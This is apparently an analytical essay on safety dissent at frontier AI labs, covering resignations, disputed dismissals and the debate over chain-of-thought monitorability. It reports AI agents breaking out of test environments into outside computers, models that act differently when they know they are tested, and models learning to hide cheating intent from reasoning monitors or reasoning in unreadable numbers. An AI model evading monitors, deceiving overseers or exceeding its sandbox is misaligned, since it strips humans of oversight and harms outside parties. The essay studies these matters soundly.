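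Computing power and new ideas are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small models and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A staff member with a rival method might see only the smaller gain in a small trial, and would need 100,000 times as much computing power to see the larger one. Managers could reject the method on the evidence, without any bias against it, and still be wrong. They could make the same mistake with a safer way of building AI that only works well at scale.

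So the labs can change their methods quickly when a new one makes models more capable. They may not do the same when the only benefit is safety. Some changes also create new safety problems, as in the dispute over models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

### The argument that success has settled the matter

Leaders of frontier labs can fairly reply to critics of scaling that such critics have usually been wrong. Critics predicted that language models would stop improving, lose track of long answers and merely repeat text they had seen. In 2026 the models are proving new mathematical results, and Claude helps Anthropic's engineers write code, run experiments and train the next Claude. A manager who gives little weight to the next prediction that progress will stall is learning from experience rather than suppressing dissent.

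It would be a mistake to treat doubts about safety the same way. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a new model is honest and that it behaves honestly only while people are checking. The model then does brilliantly on a set of science problems. If either kind of model had a 90 percent chance of doing so, the probability that this one is honest is now

$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.5$

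which is where it started. The result was informative about capability and told the researcher nothing about honesty.

| Doubt | What the success of 2026 says about it |
|---|---|
| Larger models will soon stop improving | It was wrong, at least so far |
| Errors multiply until long answers fail | It was mostly wrong, because models learned to correct themselves |
| Predicting words will not teach a machine to act in the physical world | It remains open |
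| Nobody knows what is in the training data | Nothing, since a model can succeed with undocumented data |
| A model may behave well only when people are checking | Very little, and the doubt matters more as models become more capable |

The way labs overcame the problem in LeCun's formula does not resolve doubts about whether models are honest. Labs could train models to correct mistakes in mathematics and code by rewarding valid proofs and programs that run, which a computer can check. Nobody has a similar check for honesty. Rewarding answers that look honest to a human judge could produce an honest model, or one that is good at convincing judges.

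Hundreds of millions of people use these models every day without disaster, which is evidence about how they behave in ordinary use, and anyone who said that large networks could never learn to follow instructions was wrong about safety as well as capability. But evidence from one generation of models may not carry over to a more capable one, particularly if testing does not keep up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are already becoming harder to measure.

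The people who won the argument about capability don't claim to have settled the one about safety. Kaplan cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight, and Pachocki published OpenAI's figures because he thought shared safety measures were urgent. The risk is probably greater lower in the organization, with a manager who has watched colleagues wrongly predict one failure after another and has stopped listening to any of them. That manager could start by asking what each critic had predicted. A critic who said the model would fail the science problems has lost some credibility, but one who expected it to pass and feared what it would do afterwards has not.

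## Resignations over safety

Most people who have resigned from frontier labs over safety accepted their lab's method, unlike Gebru and LeCun, who left companies whose method they rejected. The first large group to leave over safety believed in the method more firmly than almost anyone.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and he and several former colleagues set up Anthropic in early 2021. His co-founders included Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, listed first on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, listed first on the GPT-3 paper. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed at OpenAI that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without end, and that they also needed work on safety. He later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision,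 and better to go and carry out your own. When he left, OpenAI said it supported the move and expected the new project to involve less product development and more research.

Amodei was running a competitor when he gave these accounts, so he had a reason to present the split as one of principle. But his description fits what the group did next, which was to keep the technical bet and change who was in charge of it. Their exit probably also made OpenAI more uniform, as Schneider's theory predicts, because it removed people who believed in scaling and were unusually worried about the results. It also gave OpenAI a rival, which made it harder to stop the race that people who left later complained about.

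### Hinton, Kokotajlo and the Superalignment team

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He wrote that Google had acted very responsibly, but he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. Such loyalty can keep people quiet even if nobody has threatened them.

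Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He put his equity at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement. He told the New York Times that he had urged Sam Altman in 2023 to put more of the company's effort into safety, and that Altman had agreed but little had changed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems.

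The best-documented dispute of that year was about computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over those four years.

That promise was smaller and vaguer than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and so owed the team 20, and then tripled its total to 300 within a year. If it gave the team all 20 units at once, the team would have had about 7 percent of the total. If it spread them evenly over four years, the team would have had 5 units that year, or less than 2 percent.

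Leike resigned in May 2024, a day after Sutskever announced his own departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to The American Bazaar, he also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

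Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI Promised 20% of Its Computing Power*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI never delivered the promised share. The sources said its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. Only ten months of the four years had passed, so on the loosest reading of the promise OpenAI could still have caught up later, but dissolving the team made that unlikely.

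OpenAI's technical bet on scaling probably doesn't explain this. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to run many copies of it on the alignment problem. That plan fit the bet about as well as a safety plan could. If leaders still left the team short of resources, the likelier reason is that the same processors could train the next product or serve paying customers.

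### Publishing, advertising and "what matters most"

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024. OpenAI publicly supported his decision and disbanded his team. He wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either, but added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He left mainly because OpenAI's growing prominence made it hard for him to publish on everything he thought important, and because an outsider could be more impartial. He also urged his remaining colleagues to keep raising concerns, because OpenAI would not make the right decisions if they gave in to groupthink.

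Tom Cunningham, who did economic research at OpenAI and left in September 2025, made a similar complaint. According to The American Bazaar, he reportedly told colleagues in an internal message that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI. Cunningham studied economics rather than extinction risk, but his complaint is relevant because staff who can't publish an unwelcome finding can't easily get outsiders to check it.

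Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and published her reasons in the New York Times in February 2026. She wrote that people had told the chatbot about their fears, illnesses and relationships, and that income from advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit what they had shared, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly and to keep them from influencing answers. She thought its incentives would lead it to weaken those promises over time.

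Mrinank Sharma's letter was much less specific. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reported that he had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its creation in early 2025. He had also worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Briefly's summary of the news, published under the same title, quotes his claim that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not identify any decision that Anthropic had got wrong, and the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that he left to devote himself to writing and poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

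A reader can take Sharma's sentence about pressure as a serious accusation or as a remark about working life. Sharma gave no example that Anthropic could answer or outsiders could check.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry. Coxon thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He particularly feared self-improving AI, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes as a hypothetical future system that could automatically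 improve its own capabilities.

According to the Israeli news site Calcalist, he wrote that "many" at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had grasped them but raced anyway, believing "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". His comparison is unusually useful because few people have worked on the same thing at both labs.

If Coxon is right, people at OpenAI often don't become concerned about safety, while people at Anthropic do and say so, but this still changes little. The strategic bet explains the Anthropic case well, because people who accept it can treat a warning that AI could kill everyone as a reason to continue. They can welcome a colleague who gives that warning without seeing it as a reason to stop.

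Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, so he knew OpenAI much better. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks.

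Coxon also described how quickly strange behaviour becomes ordinary. He told Axios that models that know they are being tested used to be science fiction, but were now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". NASA's engineers came to regard burned seals in much the same way, though Coxon, unlike most of them, was still alarmed.

Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported the half of Coxon's account that he was less well placed to judge. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called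 Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies are better evidence than the resignation. All three people still had jobs, and presumably shares, to lose. Their comments also came close to dissent about the approach, since nobody at the company knows how to make a much more capable system of this kind safe. But they did not conclude that Anthropic should drop the approach, and they kept working there.

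Speaking so plainly drew criticism from outside the company. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. An employer that reads such reactions might well prefer its staff to say less next time, even if it agrees with them.

Coxon had claimed that senior people sound more measured in public than in private, and his next public appearance offered a small illustration. On October 5 he testified to the New York City Council that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Izaguirre (2026) reports in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that he described a start-up mindset of "Move fast, break things, fix them later". The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies'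 representatives to quantify the risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable", an answer Menin called flippant.

Dwyer's answer is defensible, since a company that rejects a 1 percent risk does not need to know whether the true figure is 20 percent. It is also the kind of answer a company expects its head of policy to give. Hubinger, by contrast, had volunteered a number in a post under his own name. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the witnesses due to appear with Coxon included Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. By leaving their labs, all three gave up the chance to argue from inside but gained a much larger audience.

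### How much the resignation changed

The industry seemed to change course within days. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems from within the company. Altman agreed the same day and said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without making similar promises. On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

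Coxon's posts came first, but so did many other events. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes Anthropic's earlier call, from around June, for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covers these incidents alongside the open letter on pacing. Both companies paused some evaluations while they improved their monitoring, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Nolan also reported steps to pause training. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, had been pressing Anthropic for details of its incidents since August 10 and wanted full answers by September 15. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident the day after Coxon resigned.

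OpenAI's training pause is the development least attributable to Coxon. The company began it on the day news broke that its agents had gotten into US government websites, which is enough to explain the pause. OpenAI had also started training a much more powerful model on August 28, so the July break-ins had not stopped it for long. Coxon's warning had not stopped the training in the seventeen days before the pause either.

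Coxon's influence on Amodei's essay is harder to judge. The essay appeared four days after the resignation and also concerned the race. In the nearly eight weeks since Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in, no chief executive of a leading lab had promised to slow down, so the timing suggests that Coxon had some influence. But the essay asked for something Anthropic already supported in principle, and Amodei had signed the July letter. Crediting Coxon with the policy would go too far, though he may have affected when Amodei published the essay and how urgently he made the case.

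Earlier resignations offer a rough comparison with Coxon's. Leike's 2024 post made a similar complaint and drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter drew about 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's drew more than 100 million. No industry-wide slowdown followed Leike's or Sharma's departure, so a safety researcher's resignation is clearly not enough to cause one by itself. Lichtenberg argues that public opinion had changed in the meantime. Most Americans turned against new data centres during 2026, and at least 71 percent opposed one in their own area. He also suggests that the posts set off an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma.

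Coxon gave much of the credit to the break-ins. According to Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, he called the attack on Hugging Face a warning flare that made pacing agreements between American labs more feasible. The resignation was probably the main reason Hubinger, Marks and Benton spoke out, since they were replying to it directly.

Some lab employees gave warnings without resigning. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report of September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If that report is right, staff had raised the problem with people who could act, but a break-in prompted the action that their warnings had not. The reported concern with the schedule points to commercial pressure or rivalry rather than faith in scaling.

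### Coding the cases

The table sorts these departures by what the leavers objected to. "Governance" covers who makes decisions and what the company allows staff to publish.

| Who left | Lab and date | Complaint | Raised internally first? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Leaders' vision gave safety too little weight | Yes, by their account | Governance |
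| Hinton | Google, May 2023 | None about Google; wanted to speak freely | Not applicable | The technology in general |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Company would not act responsibly near AGI | Yes, with Altman | Race, governance |
| Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety team lacked computing power and priority | Yes, for some time | Resources, products |
| Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Limits on publishing; no lab is ready | Yes, he often raised concerns | Governance |
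| Cunningham | OpenAI, September 2025 | Reluctance to publish critical research | Unclear before his parting message | Governance |
| Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Unclear | Products |
| Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Unclear | Too general to place |
| Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Race to self-improving AI | Unclear | Race, governance |

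Nobody in the table objected mainly to scaling as a method. Coxon comes closest, because he objected to letting AI systems improve themselves, which is a way of building AI as well as a question of speed. But he told the council that AI could have tremendous benefits and transparency and safeguards would make a loss of control less likely. More time and better safeguards would address much of his complaint, so it still counts as dissent within the approach.

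That gap in the table counts against one version of the lock-in claim. If many employees privately thought that large neural networks could never be safe, and kept quiet to protect their careers, some should say so after leaving. Those who left were willing to criticise their leaders, their employers' products and the race, sometimes in very strong terms, but they mostly did not criticise the method. Career concerns may still have kept them quiet, since a researcher who wants another job in the field will probably work on scaling there too. The simpler explanation is that people who reject the method rarely join a frontier lab.

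At least four of the nine cases began with internal complaints, as one would expect from Miceli and Near's work on whistle-blowing. Altman reportedly agreed with Kokotajlo in private, and he agreed with Leike in public. Agreeing with a concern and then carrying on is not strictly suppression, but it may look much the same to the person who raised the concern.

Six of the nine cases come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, the lab most clearly founded on scaling. Anthropic may have fewer because it treats its critics better, because its strategic bet gives worried people a reason to stay, or because it was smaller and younger for most of the period. Nine cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

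### Who writes a resignation letter

The table omits people who leave quietly and people who are content. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 16,000 staff in total in July 2026, according to LinkedIn. If one in ten leaves in a year, that is 1,600 departures, including Hitzig, Sharma and Coxon. Their three public statements don't show whether nearly all the others left for reasons such as better pay or a shorter commute, or whether, say, 200 left over safety and said nothing.

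Sutskever joined the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Lichtenberg writes that he later resigned amid disputes over the priority of safety. But when he left, he praised OpenAI's leaders and said he was confident that they would build safe and beneficial AGI. Anyone who classified his departure by that statement alone would have missed the disputes and counted him as satisfied.

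Satisfied employees occasionally publish their reasons for working at a lab, usually when they join. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was going to Anthropic, and one reason was the chance to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thought that working there might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well, though he said he was not confident of it. His essay is as much a product of selection as Coxon's posts, but it records what a worried person thought before working there could change his mind. A second essay from him in a few years would be more useful than either the first or Coxon's posts.

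People who resign can also have motives they don't mention. Amodei's group started a competitor, and Leike went to work for it. Someone who is tired, has lost an argument or has missed a promotion may cite safety because it sounds better in public. It is harder to suspect Coxon of hidden motives, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from damage to Anthropic, but he judged OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, and an industry-wide slowdown would probably have cost him money.

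## Dismissals that staff call retaliation

When a company dismisses a critic, it gives its own reason and holds most of the records that could confirm or refute it, whereas people who resign choose when to leave and how much to say about it. Outsiders have had to judge three disputes over dismissals like this at OpenAI and one at xAI, mostly from statements by people with a stake in them.

### A security memo and a shared document

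OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, and Izmailov worked on reasoning. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

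Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him he would have received only another warning if not for "the security memo".

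OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a different document, about safety and security measures, which he had shared with outside researchers for comment six months earlier. He said that colleagues often did this, and that he had first removed a reference to a planned computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in the rest, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public because OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team's four-year deadline.

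Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in June 2024 that he had seen no denial of this account. OpenAI denied it the next month, telling the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims.

Both sides agree that he shared the document but disagree about whether it contained anything secret and whether the memo mattered. If he remembers the conversation correctly, the shared document gave OpenAI grounds to punish him and the memo determined how severely. But only his word supports this, and he admitted that he could have been more diplomatic. Office politics may also have played a part. The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the attempt to remove Sam Altman, and the dismissals came soon after Altman regained his seat on the board.

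### A product objection and a lawsuit

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She denies the accusation. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

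The alleged offence is unrelated to her safety work, so it matters who complained about her and when. Retaliation is less likely if the complaint came before she began to object than if it came just afterwards. Employers have good reasons to keep such complaints private, so outsiders may never learn these details.

The dispute at xAI may eventually produce better evidence. The company dismissed Devin Kim in September 2025, and a lawsuit followed in June 2026. A legal complaint and the reply to it each present one side's case. But if a case goes far enough, each side can demand the other's emails and question its witnesses under oath. Many employment disputes end in a private settlement before that happens.

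### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at about the same time. Korbak was the technical contact at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI asked METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents came to attack Hugging Face. Balesni, who had helped found the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to develop or use.

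OpenAI confirmed on October 1 that it had parted with three people, without naming them. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A week later, Korbak and colleagues published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, saying they had acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within its working norms at the time.

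OpenAI replied the next morning that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni disagreed, writing that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

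*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter and the researchers' own posts, which give a separate explanation for each person.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's explanation | Records that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | His messages to METR and the rules in force when he sent them |
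| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission, for recruiting, and later asked IT to remove the access. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | The original permission, her requests to IT and a log of what she opened |
| Balesni | The letter gives none | His work on agreements between companies required contact with outsiders. He removed sensitive details first and kept his managers informed | The documents he shared and his managers' replies |

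Nobody disputes that Wang opened an email she was not supposed to see, or that Korbak and Balesni exchanged information with people outside the company. The question is whether any of this broke a rule, and if so how badly. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations, but it has not described them publicly.

The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Both could be right. A rule might clearly allow staff to share only what a project needs, but if an evaluator asks for an internal discussion of why a monitor failed, somebody still has to decide whether the evaluator needs it. A contact who answers quickly may help the investigation but upset a manager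 who expected to approve each document.

In the letter, the three also responded to rumours. In September, The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that raised security concerns. They denied being its source and said the leak had damaged their own work. They had also heard allegations about a shared memo at board level, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised these with them. If the company was relying on either suspicion, it had not given them a chance to respond.

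### Open disagreement before and after

According to the letter, open disagreement was normal at OpenAI until the dismissals, and the company encouraged staff to draw on outside experts. Posts from September support the claim about disagreement. On September 10, Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang publicly warned that rushing towards self-improving AI systems was dangerous.

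OpenAI dismissed three outspoken critics within weeks of their posts, which looks like retaliation. But many lab employees were saying similar things that month, and hundreds at OpenAI had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so the company could have dismissed many others if it had wanted to punish alarming opinions.

Contact with outsiders is a more plausible trigger. It featured in the cases of Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner. Any company has legitimate reasons to control such contact, since an investigation of a break-in, for example, can involve another company's data and weaknesses that attackers could use. But outside contact also gives an internal warning much of its force, because managers can overrule an employee more easily than they can reject a published report. A lab could let staff speak freely about extinction and still weaken their dissent by restricting what they may show to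 an evaluator.

The researchers worried most about the effect on their former colleagues. If normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang told those colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. Such a chilling effect does not depend on the company's motives. Even if OpenAI was right about every violation, staff who do not know what the violations were can't tell which of their own habits could get them fired. A safety researcher who used to answer an evaluator's question in an hour may now wait for a lawyer, or not answer at all.

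The three are not neutral witnesses to this effect, and they left before most of it could appear. A rough test would be to count public posts about safety by OpenAI's staff before and after October 1 and compare the change with that at Anthropic, whose staff followed the same news but worked for a different employer. The count would miss silence inside the company, which matters more. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they had recently decided against contacting an outside expert, and why.

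The researchers had urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would assess the company's safety work from inside. Another was Apollo Research, Balesni's former employer. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to drop METR, although it could still have wanted a more cautious contact person.

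The programme also has rules for assessors' discussions with employees, and the letter had asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the programme did not provide the employee-level access Altman had promised on September 12. The three researchers do not appear to have sued, so no court is likely to examine the records soon.

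### Telling retaliation from enforcement

Safety researchers are more likely than most employees to break a confidentiality rule, because their work involves reading alarming material and often showing it to others. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers who work with outsiders and 1,000 other staff. Over a year, ten people in each group improperly share confidential information, and the lab dismisses five from each. It has dismissed 5 percent of the safety researchers and 0.5 percent of the other staff. That tenfold difference looks like retaliation, even though the lab dismissed half the offenders in each group.

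Now suppose that the lab dismisses eight of the ten safety researchers who broke the rule and two of the ten others who broke it. Everyone it dismissed broke the rule, so its public statement is true. But it dismissed safety researchers four times as often for the same offence. Proof of a breach therefore does not rule out retaliation, and outsiders need to know what happened to other people who did the same thing.

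Even that comparison can mislead if the lab looks harder for some people's breaches than for others':

$P(\text{dismissed} \mid \text{breach}) = P(\text{found} \mid \text{breach}) \times P(\text{dismissed} \mid \text{found})$

If a lab searches its critics' accounts and finds 80 percent of their breaches, but finds only 20 percent of everybody else's, critics lose their jobs four times as often per breach, even if the lab gives everyone it catches the same punishment. So it matters why an investigation began. In Aschenbrenner's case, somebody went back to a six-month-old document. OpenAI might have come across it while following up a leak, or might have been looking for a reason to dismiss him. Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell over confidential files raises the same question.

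The best comparison for the October cases would be with other people who spoke to METR, or with executives' assistants and recruiters who opened the wrong email. If OpenAI usually gave them a reminder about the rules, dismissing Wang for the same thing would be hard to explain, but if it usually dismissed them, her complaint would be much weaker. The breaches would have to be similarly serious, and three people are a small sample. If OpenAI dismissed half the people who committed such a breach, it would dismiss all three by chance about one time in eight.

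Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because somebody who criticises their employer every week will have done so within a week of any dismissal. It would be more useful to know when managers learned of the alleged breach. METR published its report in late August. If OpenAI had known about Korbak's messages since then and acted only after the posts in September, the delay would point towards retaliation. If it found the messages in late September, the timing would have an innocent explanation. That week, on September 30, the Washington Post reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had begun to investigate safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation gave OpenAI a proper reason to be stricter about information and, on a less generous view, a reason to get rid of people who might talk.

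Written reasons would help because a company that states its case at the time can't easily change it later. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal orally, at a meeting with the head of safety, and that a security guard then walked him out. The public account has also varied. The first news reports said the violations included work with an outside evaluator, but OpenAI's statement to Forlini a week later did not connect the dismissals with METR. The variation may reflect different reporters and sources rather than a change in OpenAI's position.

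OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for saying little in public, including the privacy of the people it dismissed. It could still tell each of them in writing which rule they broke and when, and show the evidence to someone independent.

A manager may also have mixed motives, being sincerely angry about a leaked document and glad to lose a difficult colleague. It then helps to ask whether the company would have dismissed someone who did the same thing but had never objected. The public evidence doesn't prove either side's case about October. The researchers' explanations are specific enough for OpenAI to refute if it has the evidence, but OpenAI's accusation is too general for them to answer.

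### Models that are harder to monitor

Hardly any of this concerned the technical approach. Aschenbrenner asked for better security, and he believed in scaling more firmly than most. Two months after his dismissal he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that used trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible. Beiermeister objected to a product. The letter from Korbak and colleagues comes closer to the technical approach, because one of its three recommendations would limit how OpenAI builds its models.

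A reasoning model writes out its working as text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The text serves partly as working memory, because a network can do only so much calculation per token and has to write down intermediate results and read them back when a problem is hard. A monitor, often another AI model, can also read the text and may catch the model planning to cheat or to deceive its users. Monitorability is how well a monitor can do this.

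*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper led by Korbak and Balesni, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity. Its co-authors came from several companies and institutes and included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen. The paper warned that training which rewards only correct answers might let the reasoning drift into a shorthand that people can't follow. Punishing a model for what it writes can be worse. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a model penalised for stating its intention to cheat could learn to cheat without stating it.

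A change of architecture could remove the text altogether. A model might pass long lists of numbers from one step to the next, instead of words. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the token can carry at most

$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$

of information. A list of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 65,536 bits, which is nearly 4,000 times as much. A network would probably use only a small part of that room. But the difference shows why a developer might be tempted to let a model reason in numbers, and why a person could not simply read the result.

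It is not publicly known how far OpenAI has gone in this direction. The letter states that the monitorability of frontier models is getting worse, and that Korbak investigated the cause of a drop in "Astra-class models". It calls the new architectures in The Information's article "supposed", and doesn't confirm that they exist or that they caused the drop. The three recommended that no lab go ahead with changes that further reduce monitorability while labs rely on monitoring for safety.

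There is a reasonable argument against giving up a more capable design to keep a model's reasoning readable, because the text is an unreliable guide to what the model is doing. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it said so only about a quarter of the time. The argument would be stronger if researchers learned to read a network's internal numbers directly. But the model could easily use those hints without writing anything down, whereas a long and complicated plan would be harder to carry out without notes. And a lab that gives up monitoring before it has a replacement is relying on research that may not succeed.

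OpenAI's leaders do not seem to reject the concern. The letter quotes Pachocki as calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", and says he wants to prevent a race into designs that nobody can monitor. Balesni thought senior people supported his attempt to get several companies to agree on limits. If so, he was not dismissed for holding a forbidden opinion about technology. A lab that keeps its models readable will lose ground if a rival does not, so the labs need an agreement. His task was awkward because reaching one requires the labs to tell each other something about how their models work, which confidentiality rules exist to prevent.

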